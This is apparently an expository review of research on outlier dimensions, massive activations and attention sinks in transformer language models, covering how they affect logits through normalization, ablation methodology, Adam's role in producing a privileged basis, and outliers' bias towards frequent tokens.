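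A gate multiplies the output of attention by a factor that depends on the input, so the model can turn a head down without a sink. A learnable sink adds a term to the softmax denominator that belongs to no token. If $s_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $b$ is the learned term, the weight on token $j$ becomes

$$a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{b}+\sum_k e^{s_k}} .$$

The weights on the real tokens can now add up to much less than 1.

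| Model | Attention sink | Massive activations | Residual sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Yes | Coordinates 1423 and 1806, above 1,000 at the first token | Coordinate 1423 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-Next (gate) | Weaker | None prominent; largest value 38.5 | Coordinate 1572 |
| GPT-OSS (learnable sink) | None on real tokens | None | Yes |

Massive activations disappear with either change, but residual sinks remain in all four models. The categories can overlap, as in coordinate 1423 of Qwen3-235B. Its value exceeds 1,000 at the first token and is much smaller but still large at most other tokens. The only other coordinate with a massive activation at the first token is 1806, which the Qwen team does not name as a residual sink.

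The four finished models differ in much more than their attention, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. An and colleagues trained five versions of GPT-2 on about 2 billion tokens each, changing only the attention formula. Massive activations formed in the standard version, in one that added a fixed learned vector to the attention output, and in one that added a vector whose strength depended on the context. They did not form in the version with an extra learned key and value that could absorb attention, or in the version that scaled the attention output by an input-dependent factor. The last two changes let a head reduce what it takes from the real tokens, which the added vectors do not.

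The Qwen team's training runs also show that residual sinks can persist when the attention mechanism changes. In a 2-billion-parameter model with standard attention, the largest activation was about 6,000. With linear attention, which has no softmax, the peak fell to about 510 and massive activations disappeared, but residual sinks remained. With a gate on standard attention, the peak was still about 2,800, even though the Qwen team describes the remaining outliers as mainly residual sinks. That value would easily pass the absolute part of Sun and colleagues' test, so identifying a massive activation requires checking how many tokens share it as well as its size.

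This distinction affects how each kind of outlier can influence a logit. Since the logits come from the last position, a massive activation at the first token can influence them only through attention. An and colleagues also found that massive activations fade in the final layers, which add values of the opposite sign. A residual sink, by contrast, is present at the last position. However, the Qwen team averaged over all layers, and those averages do not show how large each sink is in the final hidden state.

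### Last-layer values after the final normalization

Macocco and colleagues report that most outlier dimensions in the last layer are not outliers in earlier layers. They take this as a sign that last-layer outliers have a role specific to producing the output. The comparison depends on whether the values were all taken before normalization or all taken after it.

The paper appears to read last-layer values after the final normalization. It computes a token's logit as the plain dot product of these values and the token vector, which is correct only after that step. It also considers the final normalization's gains and biases as possible causes of the outliers, and these parameters cannot enlarge earlier values.

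In one ablation, Macocco and colleagues kept only a few random coordinates, as many as the model had outlier dimensions (12 of 4,096 in Llama-3-8B), and set the rest to zero. The probability of the correct token fell to about that of a uniform guess over the vocabulary and barely varied between passages. This is further evidence that they zeroed the coordinates after RMSNorm. If they had done so before, the division would have enlarged the 12 remaining coordinates in Llama-3-8B to a typical size of about 18, and the logits would have varied with the passage.

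The paper does not state at what point it reads the earlier layers' activations. Its models come from Hugging Face, whose software library returns a list of hidden states, one for the embedding and one for each layer. A user's question on the company's forum, *Last layer hidden state*, concerns whether the last of GPT-2's 13 vectors has passed through the final LayerNorm, which their names do not show. In the library's code for GPT-2, Llama and Pythia it has, while the earlier vectors come straight from the residual stream. If Macocco and colleagues used this list unchanged, their count of outliers that are new in the last layer compares normalized vectors with unnormalized ones.

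The mismatch could create new outliers in two ways. First, the final gain multiplies each coordinate by a different number, so an ordinary coordinate with a gain of 10 can enter the top 1%, and a very large coordinate with a tiny gain can drop out. Second, the division in normalization changes the ranking across passages. Before normalization, passages with long residual vectors account for a disproportionate share of the top 1%. Afterwards, every vector has the same length apart from the effects of the gain and bias.

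In Pythia-12B's final normalization, 52 gains lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, and 16 of them belong to the model's 36 outlier dimensions, compared with about 0.4 expected by chance. Of the 39 similarly extreme biases, 20 belong to outlier dimensions. The final normalization may therefore have produced some of Pythia's new outliers. This explanation is weaker for Llama-3-8B, where Macocco and colleagues trace the large values to the last feed-forward layer and see no such effect of the gain.

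To compare outlier counts across layers on the same basis, one could either count last-layer outliers before the final normalization or apply that normalization to every earlier layer before counting. Neither choice changes the definition of a last-layer outlier, and the values after normalization are the right ones for studying direct contributions to the logits.

### Why the large values lie on coordinate axes

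Trained models have what researchers call a privileged basis, meaning that their important directions do not lie at arbitrary angles to the coordinate axes. We would expect arbitrary angles because attention and feed-forward layers read the residual stream through matrices, and a matrix can read a mixture of coordinates as easily as a single one. As the previous section showed, a rotated model can give the same logits without any extreme coordinate.

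Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on the inner workings of neural networks, measured the effect with kurtosis. For a vector $x$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$K=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4 .$$

Values from a bell curve have a kurtosis of 3. A few extreme coordinates raise it sharply because kurtosis uses the fourth power of each value's distance from the mean. For example, a vector with 4,096 entries and a norm of 64 has a kurtosis of about 626 if one entry is 40 and the others follow a bell curve around zero. When Elhage, Lasenby and Olah applied a fixed random rotation to real residual stream vectors, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3. Since the rotation changed only the vectors' orientation relative to the axes, the heavy tail was a property of the original axes.

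LayerNorm's mean subtraction and per-coordinate gains depend on the choice of axes, but they were not the cause of the privileged basis. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah trained models with a version of LayerNorm that does not subtract the mean and has one learned scale for the whole vector, so rotating its input only rotates its output. These models still developed a privileged basis.

They also considered floating-point arithmetic. Computers store each coordinate as a separate number with limited precision, so rounding errors depend on the choice of axes, and a model might in principle exploit this. They ruled this out too, which left Adam, the optimizer that sets the size of each parameter's update during training. They identified Adam as the cause only provisionally.

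Adam keeps a running average $m$ of each parameter's gradient and a running average $v$ of its square. With learning rate $\eta$ and a tiny constant $\epsilon$, it updates each parameter $\theta_i$ by

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i-\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon}.$$

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the parameters $\theta$ to $\theta-\eta g$, where $g$ is the gradient and $\eta$ is the learning rate. If a rotation $Q$ is applied to the parameters, the gradient rotates too, and the update gives $Q\theta-\eta Qg = Q(\theta-\eta g)$. SGD therefore follows the same path whichever axes are used. Adam's path depends on the axes because Adam divides each coordinate of its update by a running root-mean-square of that coordinate's gradients.

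Suppose a model has two parameters and the gradient is $(5, 1)$. SGD moves five times as far along the first axis as along the second. On its first step, Adam divides each entry by its own magnitude, so it moves equally far along both. If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes $(5.1, 0)$, Adam moves straight along the gradient. The direction of Adam's step therefore depends on the choice of axes, unlike SGD's. In a transformer, each weight that writes to the residual stream writes to one coordinate, so scaling every weight separately treats those coordinates differently from other directions. Adam can favour the axes for this reason, but this doesn't explain why a few coordinates become very large.

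Caples and Neuhaus (2024) tested the suspicion in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They trained language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and tracked excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3. As training with Adam went on, a few coordinates in the middle layer stood out increasingly, and excess kurtosis rose. The privileged basis did not appear with SGD. They concluded that Adam's coordinate-wise scaling causes it.

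This result is the best evidence on the question because it comes from changing the optimizer directly and agrees with the earlier process of elimination. However, the models were small and the text was simple. SGD also tends to train transformers less well than Adam, and outliers may be less useful to a model that has learned less.

A random rotation lowers kurtosis to 3, so a low value can mean either that a model has no dominant direction or that it has one at an angle to the axes. Caples and Neuhaus's result is therefore stronger evidence that Adam aligns large values with coordinates than that Adam creates them. Computing the principal components could show whether a model with low kurtosis has a dominant direction.

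Other evidence suggests that alignment and size have partly different causes. The Qwen team changed the architecture and trained models with much smaller activations while keeping Adam, so Adam alone does not make large values inevitable. They also cite He and colleagues (2024), who found that outliers persist without LayerNorm's gains and attributed this to normalization itself. This is compatible with the experiment that ruled out LayerNorm as the cause of alignment. A normalization with no preferred axes can still lead a model to make some direction large, because that direction changes the shared denominator. The optimizer can then determine where the direction lies.

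Which coordinate becomes large seems to depend partly on chance during training. The coordinate numbers 1423, 1572 and 1415 have no meaning outside their own models. Macocco and colleagues followed the last layer of Pythia-12B through training and found 38 outlier dimensions at step 4,000, only 11 of which were among the 36 in the finished model. At step 64,000 there were 21 outliers, and 18 of them were also outliers in the finished model.

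### Outlier size and the frequency of the input token

The value of a large coordinate can vary from token to token. Puccetti and colleagues found that in BERT and RoBERTa, the size of the outlier coordinates correlates with how often the token at that position occurs in the pre-training data. Macocco and colleagues, summarizing this work, add that the correlation weakens in later layers.

This correlation concerns the input token. In "the capital of France", the hidden state at "of" belongs to a very frequent input token, while the token a model should predict there is much rarer. Macocco and colleagues' outlier dimensions favour frequent tokens as outputs, and neither result implies the other.

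The outliers in BERT may also be closer to massive activations than to residual sinks. Puccetti and colleagues link them to a "vertical" attention pattern, in which many positions attend to the same special token, as with an attention sink. The Qwen team classes most of the outliers reported in BERT with massive activations. In Llama-2-7B, An and colleagues found massive activations at the start of the text and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops, and full stops are among the most frequent tokens. A few such tokens with very large values could produce much of a correlation with token frequency.

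Puccetti and colleagues' title states that frequency drives the outliers, but a correlation alone cannot establish this. Frequent tokens also tend to carry less meaning, and some mark boundaries in the text. Comparing equally frequent tokens that differ in these respects would help show whether frequency itself matters.

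## Four ways one large coordinate can act on the logits

A large coordinate of the final hidden state enters the calculation of every logit twice. It adds one term to the dot product with the token vector, and it increases the root mean square by which RMSNorm divides all the terms. A model can use either effect or both. If the coordinate is already large in an earlier layer, it can also change what later layers compute when they read it.

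### The coordinate's own term and the shared denominator

Let coordinate $k$ have the value $a$ before the final normalization, and let $R$ be the length of the vector that the other $d-1$ coordinates form. As before, $w_t$ is the vector of token $t$ with the gain included. Without an output bias, the logit is

$$z_t(a)=\frac{w_{tk}\,a+m_t}{\rho(a)},\qquad m_t=\sum_{i\neq k} w_{ti}x_i,\qquad \rho(a)=\sqrt{\frac{a^2+R^2}{d}} .$$

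The term $w_{tk}a$ comes from the large coordinate and $m_t$ from everything else. Both have the same denominator, which grows with $a$.

The vector's overall length cancels, so what matters is the size of $a$ relative to it. Write $s=a/\sqrt{a^2+R^2}$ for this ratio, and $\hat r$ for the vector of the other coordinates scaled to length 1. The formula becomes

$$z_t=\sqrt{d}\,\Big[\,s\,w_{tk}+\sqrt{1-s^2}\;(w_t\cdot\hat r)\Big].$$

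The square of $s$ is the coordinate's share of the vector's squared length. As $s$ rises from 0 to 1, so does the weight on the coordinate's own entries, while the weight on everything else falls from 1 to 0.

A coordinate has to be very large before normalization shrinks the other coordinates' contributions to the logits by much. In a vector of 4,096 entries, a coordinate 20 times the typical size of the others holds 9% of the squared length and shrinks their contributions by less than 5%. To halve them, it would have to be 111 times the typical size. Several outliers together can shrink the rest more because their squares add up. In a vector of 5,120 entries, 36 coordinates at ten times the typical size shrink the rest by 23%.

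All of this depends on the coordinates sharing a denominator. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* uses Dynamic Tanh, a replacement for normalization, as a comparison. Dynamic Tanh computes $\gamma\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$ for each coordinate separately, so a large input in one coordinate doesn't change the other outputs.

### Adding

If $s$ is the same on every input, the coordinate acts as a fixed bias, always adding $\sqrt{d}\,s\,w_{tk}$ to the logit of token $t$. The factor $\sqrt{1-s^2}$ is constant too, so the model could get the same result with shorter token vectors. The coordinate is not a gate, because a constant $s$ cannot control how much the other coordinates count. Macocco and colleagues describe the outlier dimensions of most of the models they studied as a nearly constant push towards frequent tokens, which the other coordinates must outweigh when a rarer token fits.

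Even if $a$ is constant before normalization, the amount it adds to a logit can vary. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, an $a$ of 40 becomes 33.9 after normalization if the other coordinates have a typical size of 1, and 19.1 if their typical size is 2.

A coordinate can also vary with the context and still affect the logits almost entirely by adding its own term. If $s$ ranges from 0 to 0.1, the normalized coordinate ranges from 0 to 6.4, which can change a logit considerably, but the terms from the other coordinates shrink by at most 0.5%.

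### Rescaling

If the gain on the coordinate is close to zero, then $w_{tk}$ is close to zero for every token, and the coordinate affects the logits only by shrinking the other terms. With 4,096 coordinates of typical size 1, raising $a$ from 0 to 64 increases the denominator from 1 to 1.41, so every logit shrinks to 71% of its former value. A token that led another by 2 now leads by 1.41, and the odds in its favour fall from 7.4 to 4.1. The ranking stays the same, but the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, goes up.

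The Qwen team's residual sink at coordinate 304 fits this description, since its gain falls as low as 0.004. The gain doesn't have to be small, though. If all token vectors have the same entry at a coordinate, that coordinate adds the same amount to every logit, which cancels in the softmax. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes neurons that have much the same effect by writing to directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero.

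In an appendix, the Qwen team derive a bound on the size of the whole normalized vector. Let $g_{\max}$ be the largest gain in magnitude, and suppose that the gain at the outlier is at most $\epsilon g_{\max}$. Then

$$\mathrm{RMS}(h)\le g_{\max}\sqrt{(1-s^2)+\epsilon^2 s^2}.$$

To prove it, first scale the hidden state to length 1. The outlier then contributes $s^2$ to the squared length and the other coordinates contribute $1-s^2$. RMSNorm multiplies this vector by $\sqrt{d}$ and by the gains. If we replace every gain outside the outlier by the largest one, the squared length can only grow, and it is then at most $d\,g_{\max}^2\,[(1-s^2)+\epsilon^2s^2]$. Dividing by $d$ and taking the square root gives the bound. (The printed proof divides by the root mean square where it needs the ordinary length, but this slip does not affect the result.)

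With a largest gain of 1 and $\epsilon=0.004$, the bound is 0.71 when the outlier holds half of the squared length and 0.10 when it holds 99%. If the outlier's gain is as large as any other, $\epsilon$ is 1 and the bound does not fall.

An upper limit can fall while the quantity below it rises, so the bound alone does not prove that the vector shrinks. For a fixed pattern in the other coordinates, though, we can write the size exactly:

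$$\mathrm{RMS}(h)^2=(1-s^2)\,G^2+s^2g_k^2,\qquad G^2=\sum_{i\ne k} g_i^2\,\hat r_i^{\,2}.$$

It falls as the outlier grows whenever the outlier's gain $g_k$ is smaller in magnitude than $G$, a weighted average of the other gains. This condition is easily met when most gains are close to 1 and the outlier's is 0.004. The result applies to any RMSNorm layer, but nearly all of these layers feed into attention or feed-forward layers. It applies directly to the logits only at the final normalization.

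The formula shows that any sufficiently large coordinate can rescale the others, but a model can use the coordinate this way to adjust its confidence only if $s$ varies between inputs. If $s$ only ranges from 0.70 to 0.72, the factor on the other terms ranges from 0.71 to 0.69, which is almost constant. The coordinate's average activation, however extreme, therefore cannot show whether the model uses it to adjust confidence.

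### Mixing

When the token vectors differ at the coordinate and $s$ also varies, a larger coordinate promotes some tokens and suppresses the others. In the case of most interest, the promoted tokens are the frequent tokens of the default distribution, which is the prediction a model makes without using the context.

In a model with 768 coordinates and gains of 1, the squared length after normalization is always 768. Before normalization, the coordinates other than the large one have a typical size of 1. A default token's unembedding vector has the entry 0.3 at the large coordinate and 0 at the others. A context token's unembedding vector has 0 at the large coordinate and a component of 0.3 along the direction of the vector formed by the remaining coordinates.

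| Coordinate before normalization | Coordinate after | Length left for the rest | Default logit | Context logit | Default's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | 5 | 27.3 | 1.5 | 8.2 | −6.7 |
| 17.8 | 15 | 23.3 | 4.5 | 7.0 | −2.5 |
| 57.9 | 25 | 12.0 | 7.5 | 3.6 | 3.9 |

Between the first row and the last, the default token's logit rises by 6.0 and the context token's logit falls by 4.6, so the default token gains 10.6 relative to the context token. The coordinate is a gate because the context token's logit falls even though the evidence from the context has not changed.

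In terms of probabilities, mixing combines two distributions. Let $D_t$ be the probability of token $t$ if the large coordinate held the entire length, and $C_t$ its probability if that coordinate were zero. For a positive $s$,

$$p_t\;\propto\; D_t^{\,s}\;C_t^{\sqrt{1-s^2}} .$$

Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that move the output towards or away from the overall token frequencies, which is evidence that models do vary this balance. However, they attribute this to the neurons' direct effect on the logits, and a neuron in a feed-forward layer is not a coordinate of the residual stream. The finding makes mixing plausible but doesn't show that an outlier dimension does it through the denominator.

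### Switching

The formula for $z_t$ holds $m_t$ fixed, which is correct only for a change after the last layer. A coordinate that is large before that point can push a nonlinear unit in a later layer across its threshold, and the unit's output then becomes part of $m_t$.

Many current models use gated feed-forward units, which multiply two readings of the normalized vector after passing one of them through a function such as SiLU. SiLU is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and nearly equal to its input for strongly positive ones. Suppose a coordinate has the value $n$ and the unit computes $n \cdot \text{SiLU}(2n-8)$, where the $-8$ comes from the remaining coordinates. The output is about −0.015 at $n=1$, 64 at $n=8$ and 384 at $n=16$. It stays near zero below the threshold at $n=4$ and rises steeply above it.

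Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, report that one input coordinate of an early feed-forward layer in Llama-3.2-1B acts as a switch that triggers massive activations. They also prove that for large values the output grows with the square of the coordinate, so the output still varies in size once the switch is on.

If most of Macocco and colleagues' last-layer outliers are still absent from earlier layers when all layers are measured the same way, these coordinates can hardly act as switches, because only the final normalization and the dot products come after them.

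### Tests for each role

To find out which role a coordinate has, we can change its value from $a$ to $a'$ and compare the logits. If the change comes after the last layer, the new logits follow exactly from the old ones:

$$z'_t=\frac{\rho(a)}{\rho(a')}\,z_t+\frac{a'-a}{\rho(a')}\,w_{tk}.$$

The first term multiplies every logit by the same factor, and the second adds a pattern proportional to the coordinate's entries in the token vectors. If we make the change in an earlier layer, leave the coordinate alone afterwards, and find a difference in the logits that these two terms cannot explain, later layers must have responded to the change. One possible reason is a threshold, which we could test for by sweeping $a$ through a range of values.

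| Role | Does the effect vary with context? | Ranking or only entropy? | Response as $a$ changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | No, each token always receives the same amount | Ranking can change | Nearly linear while the denominator stays steady |
| Rescaling | Yes, if $s$ varies; all margins in one context shrink by the same factor | Only entropy | Smooth decline |
| Mixing | Yes, as the balance between default and context shifts | Both can change | Smooth, with a limit |
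| Switching | Yes, it depends on what else the later unit reads | Both can change | Flat, then steep |

An unchanged top token is weak evidence for rescaling. Adding 1 to another token's logit also leaves the top token unchanged if it leads that token by more than 1, so testing for rescaling requires comparing all the logits. In models with an output bias or a LayerNorm bias, rescaling can change the ranking.

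Correlations in ordinary text are even weaker evidence of how a large coordinate affects the logits. A difficult context may make the coordinate large and separately make the model less confident. The other coordinates may also grow with it, which would leave $s$ unchanged.

### Zeroing before and after normalization

Zeroing the coordinate before normalization removes its term from the logit and its contribution to the denominator, so the logit becomes $m_t/\rho(0)$. Zeroing it after normalization removes only its term, leaving $m_t/\rho(a)$.

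Suppose again that $a$ is 64 and the other 4,095 coordinates have a typical size of 1. A default token has an entry of 0.05 at the large coordinate, and the other coordinates add nothing to its logit. A context token has an entry of 0 at the large coordinate and $m_t=4$.

| Change | Denominator | Default logit | Context logit | Odds for the context token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 2.26 | 2.83 | 1.8 |
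| Zero before normalization | 1 | 0 | 4 | 55 |
| Zero after normalization | 1.41 | 0 | 2.83 | 17 |
| Change the denominator only | 1 | 3.2 | 4 | 2.2 |

Zeroing the coordinate before normalization removes its direct contribution to the logits and also rescales the other coordinates, so attributing the whole change to the direct contribution overstates that contribution. Zeroing it after normalization misses the rescaling. Stolfo and colleagues separate the two effects by running each ablation twice, once with the LayerNorm denominator free to change and once with it frozen at its original value.

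For RMSNorm without an output bias, zeroing coordinates before the final normalization produces logits proportional to those from zeroing them afterward, so the top token is always the same. Macocco and colleagues do not say which they did. They seem to have zeroed the coordinates afterward, but their accuracy figures for the five models with RMSNorm would be the same either way. Those figures therefore measure the coordinates' direct contributions and are not evidence for or against rescaling, which only measures that depend on the probabilities could detect.

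A change in the denominator can reverse the apparent sign of a component's effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive a version of the identity above for attention heads. Suppose a token's logit is 10 above the average and a component supplies 2 of that. Removing the component would leave 8, but if the removal also reduces the denominator by a factor of 1.41, the logit rises to 11.3 above the average.

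Rushing and Nanda observed this in Pythia-160M. When they zeroed one head in the last attention layer, the correct token's logit sometimes rose even though the head had been contributing to it. They tested another head on the 2% of tokens to which it contributed most. The denominator shrank on 100% of these tokens with zero ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 90.66% when they substituted the head's output from unrelated text. They attribute possibly 30% of self-repair, a model's tendency to compensate for a missing component, to this change in the denominator. The rest comes from later layers, which further complicates any ablation before the end of the network.

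### Zero, the mean and other replacement values

The replacement value in an ablation matters as much as where the ablation is applied. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. For example, a coordinate that is always near 40 is never 0 in normal use. Mean ablation avoids this problem, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that it leaves whatever is constant in place.

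Setting massive activations to zero can have a very different effect from setting them to their means. Sun and colleagues tried both on at most four values in the output of Llama-2-7B's second layer and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 5.47 before the change. Setting the values to zero made it infinite and reduced average accuracy on a set of question-answering and reasoning tests from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their means left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy essentially unchanged. Sun and colleagues describe these values as biases because the model needs them to be present but not to vary.

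*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on a wider range of models. Mean ablation was nearly always harmless, but the effect of zeroing the activations varied enormously between models. Perplexity on the same kind of text rose from 4.99 to 26 million in Mistral-7B and from 10.89 to 110 in Falcon-7B, but only from 6.38 to 7.09 in Gemma-2-9B. It barely changed in GPT-2, Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B. These results are for massive activations and don't directly measure the effect of outlier dimensions.

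If mean ablation does no harm, that is good evidence that the coordinate acts as a constant. Damage is harder to interpret, because the mean may be a value the model never produces. Suppose the normalized coordinate in the mixing example is 5 in half of the contexts and 25 in the other half. Its mean is 15, at which the default token loses in every context, including those where it used to win. Or suppose a coordinate is +40 half the time and −40 the other half. Its mean is zero, so mean ablation before normalization sets it to zero and enlarges every other coordinate by 18% (assuming 4,096 coordinates with a typical size of 1), even though its magnitude never varied. Resample ablation, which substitutes the coordinate's value from another input, would preserve the magnitude in this case.

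Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, note that ablating a component deletes information and may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they use optimal ablation, which replaces the component with the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones. They tested this in GPT-2 small on sentences where the model must supply the right name. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation and 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation. By this measure, most of the damage from zero ablation came from using zero, rather than a better constant, as the replacement.

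That experiment tested attention heads and feed-forward layers, so the percentages may not carry over to single coordinates. The method also works for a single coordinate, and is much simpler because the best constant is one number, which can be found by sweeping over a range of values. The same sweep shows whether the model's response is smooth or has a threshold.

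## A constant push towards frequent tokens

Macocco and colleagues zeroed the last-layer outlier dimensions in eight language models, then zeroed all the other coordinates instead. In five of the models, the outliers add a nearly constant amount to the logits of frequent tokens such as "the", which the other coordinates have to overcome whenever a rarer token is correct. The other three models do not fit this pattern, and studies of BERT and Llama-7B found the opposite effect on frequent tokens.

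### Zeroing the outliers or everything else

The test used the same 50,000 Wikipedia passages from WikiText-103 that the paper used to identify the outliers. A prediction counted as correct if the top-ranked token was the first token of the next word. Passages could stop mid-sentence, so the last word could be of any kind.

The table gives accuracy in percent and the number of different tokens that each model predicted at least once across the passages.

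| Model | Outliers | Accuracy: full | Outliers zeroed | Only outliers kept | Tokens: full | Outliers zeroed | Only outliers kept | Only random kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 4.7 | 7,504 | 11,116 | 195 | 7,254 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6 | 41.9 | 1.7 | 6,334 | 7,098 | 712 | 4,518 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2 | 41.8 | 1.2 | 8,034 | 12,030 | 150 | 2,367 |
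| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1 | 41.0 | 7.4 | 8,317 | 13,320 | 655 | 5,787 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9 | 32.2 | 1.3 | 8,171 | 11,233 | 710 | 10,236 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 0.0 | 7,911 | 9,026 | 85 | 281 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 0.1 | 8,229 | 8,539 | 79 | 373 |
| Stable LM 2 12B | 23 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 0.0 | 8,029 | 1,821 | 96 | 947 |

Zeroing 36 of Pythia-12B's 5,120 coordinates lowered its accuracy by 8.7 percentage points and made its predictions more varied. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen coordinates never changed any model's accuracy by more than 0.1%.

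This control matches the number of coordinates but not their size. If 36 coordinates are ten times as large as the rest, they make up about 41% of the vector's squared length, while 36 of the others make up about 0.4%. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from removing so much of the vector. But size alone does not explain why the predictions became more varied.

With only its outlier dimensions kept, Pythia predicted just 195 different tokens, and it predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. OLMo-2 predicted "the" for 21,532. Llama-3's most frequent predictions were "in", the comma, the opening bracket and "and". Qwen2.5 most often predicted a space, followed by "the" and the comma. These predictions are sometimes right, because "the" and "a" together make up 7.5% of the correct answers. When the same number of random dimensions was kept instead, accuracy stayed below 0.1%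 in every model.

This bias is weaker in Mistral-7B. Its most common prediction is again "the", but for only 1,665 passages, and the tokens it predicts more than 1,000 times include "two" and "large".

Accuracy depends only on the top-ranked token, so Macocco and colleagues also report surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct token. Zeroing the outliers in Pythia raised the median surprisal from 1.9 to 2.8, equivalent to a fall in probability from about 15% to 6%. The median was 9.0 when only the outliers were kept and 10.7 when only random coordinates were kept, so the correct token was roughly five times as probable with the outliers, though still very improbable.

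### Token frequency and the unembedding matrix

To measure the preference for frequent tokens, the paper compares how often each model predicts a token with how often the token occurs in WikiText-103. It fits a straight line to the logarithms of the two counts. A slope of 1 would mean that predictions grow in proportion to frequency. Pythia's slope is 1.35, so it predicts a token ten times as frequent as another about 22 times as often. Zeroing the outliers lowers the slope to 0.74 and the ratio to about 5.5.

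The table also gives the Spearman correlation, which compares the tokens' ranks by frequency with their ranks by number of predictions.

| Model | Correlation: full | Correlation: outliers zeroed | Slope: full | Slope: outliers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 0.70 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 | 0.64 | 1.23 | 1.06 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.71 | 0.58 | 1.26 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.59 | 1.24 | 0.64 |
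| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.71 | 0.52 | 1.22 | 0.95 |
| OPT-13B | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.34 | 1.25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.72 | 0.71 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| Stable LM 2 12B | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1.27 | 1.72 |

The frequencies come from WikiText-103 because most of the models' training data is not public. The choice of corpus hardly matters for "the" or the comma, which are common in almost any English text, but it matters more for the thousands of rarer tokens that also affect the slopes and correlations. Wikipedia uses words such as "species" and "album" far more often than the web as a whole. The slopes and correlations therefore measure how closely predictions follow token frequency on Wikipedia, and are a less exact measure of how closely they follow frequency in the training data.

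A large coordinate can favour frequent tokens through the unembedding matrix. Macocco and colleagues correlated each coordinate's entries across all the token vectors with the tokens' frequencies. The correlations were near zero for most ordinary coordinates but spread much more widely, both above and below zero, for the outlier dimensions. A negative correlation can still favour frequent tokens if the coordinate's value is also negative. Some ordinary coordinates also had strong correlations, and the paper does not establish what zeroing them would do.

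### "States" against "the"

If the outliers favour "the" on nearly every input, a model needs some way to predict anything else. The outliers might reverse their effect and push "the" down when another token fits better. Alternatively, they might keep pushing "the" up while the remaining coordinates push the right token up further. To decide between these explanations, Macocco and colleagues divided each logit into two sums. With $O$ as the set of outlier dimensions,

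$$z_t=\underbrace{\sum_{i\in O}u_{ti}h_i}_{O_t}+\underbrace{\sum_{i\notin O}u_{ti}h_i}_{N_t}.$$

In passages where Pythia predicts a token that its outliers favour, such as "the", $O_t$ averages about 5. This is comparable to $N_t$, even though $O_t$ sums over 36 coordinates and $N_t$ over 5,084.

Next, they looked for tokens that a model predicts equally often with and without its outliers, and "States" is one of these in Pythia. For every passage where Pythia predicts "States", they calculated both sums for "States" and for "the". If the outliers changed sides, $O_{\text{the}}$ would be negative in these passages. It was always strongly positive, at about the same level as when Pythia does predict "the". The outliers gave "States" only a modest positive amount. "States" won because the other coordinates favoured it by more than the outliers favoured "the":

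$$N_{\text{States}}-N_{\text{the}}>O_{\text{the}}-O_{\text{States}}.$$

If the outliers add 5 to the logit for "the" and 1 to the logit for "States", the other coordinates must put "States" ahead by more than 4 to make it the more probable of the two. A lead of exactly 4 makes them equally probable, although without the outliers it would make "States" about 55 times as probable as "the".

The pattern held for up to ten such tokens in each of the five models. The outliers always contributed more to the favoured tokens than to the token that had the highest logit, and the other coordinates contributed enough to that token to outweigh this. Macocco and colleagues conclude that the outliers act as a constant term that favours frequent tokens by default, which the other coordinates then correct. In the terms of the previous section, the outliers add to the logits and do not act as gates.

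The comparison is a good test of which tokens the outliers favour, because it measures differences between logits. But the choice of tokens limits what it can show about other contexts. Suppose that in some passages the outliers lower the logit of "the" relative to another token's, and the model predicts that other token as a result. Zeroing the outliers would then change the prediction, so the other token would probably not be among those the model predicts equally often with and without them. The selection therefore tends to exclude the cases that would best support the idea that the outliers' role depends on context.

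The experiment that kept only the outliers shows that they are not strictly constant. If their values were the same for every passage, the same token would always come first, but in Pythia 195 different tokens did. Rescaling all the outliers by the same factor, as RMSNorm does, would not change the ranking, so in the models with RMSNorm the outliers must vary relative to one another. It is harder to judge how much they vary. Most passages still led to one of a few tokens in Llama-3 and OLMo-2, and the total push towards "the" stayed near 5 in both kinds of Pythia passage.

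Mean ablation would test more directly how much this variation matters, but the published ablations only set the outlier dimensions to zero. These ablations also do not rule out Qiu's view, in *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, that outliers work by rescaling the other components.

### The weights behind the large values

A nearly constant activation could come from fixed parameters that enlarge the same coordinates on every input. Macocco and colleagues looked for such parameters in the output matrix of the last feed-forward layer and in the gains and biases of the final normalization.

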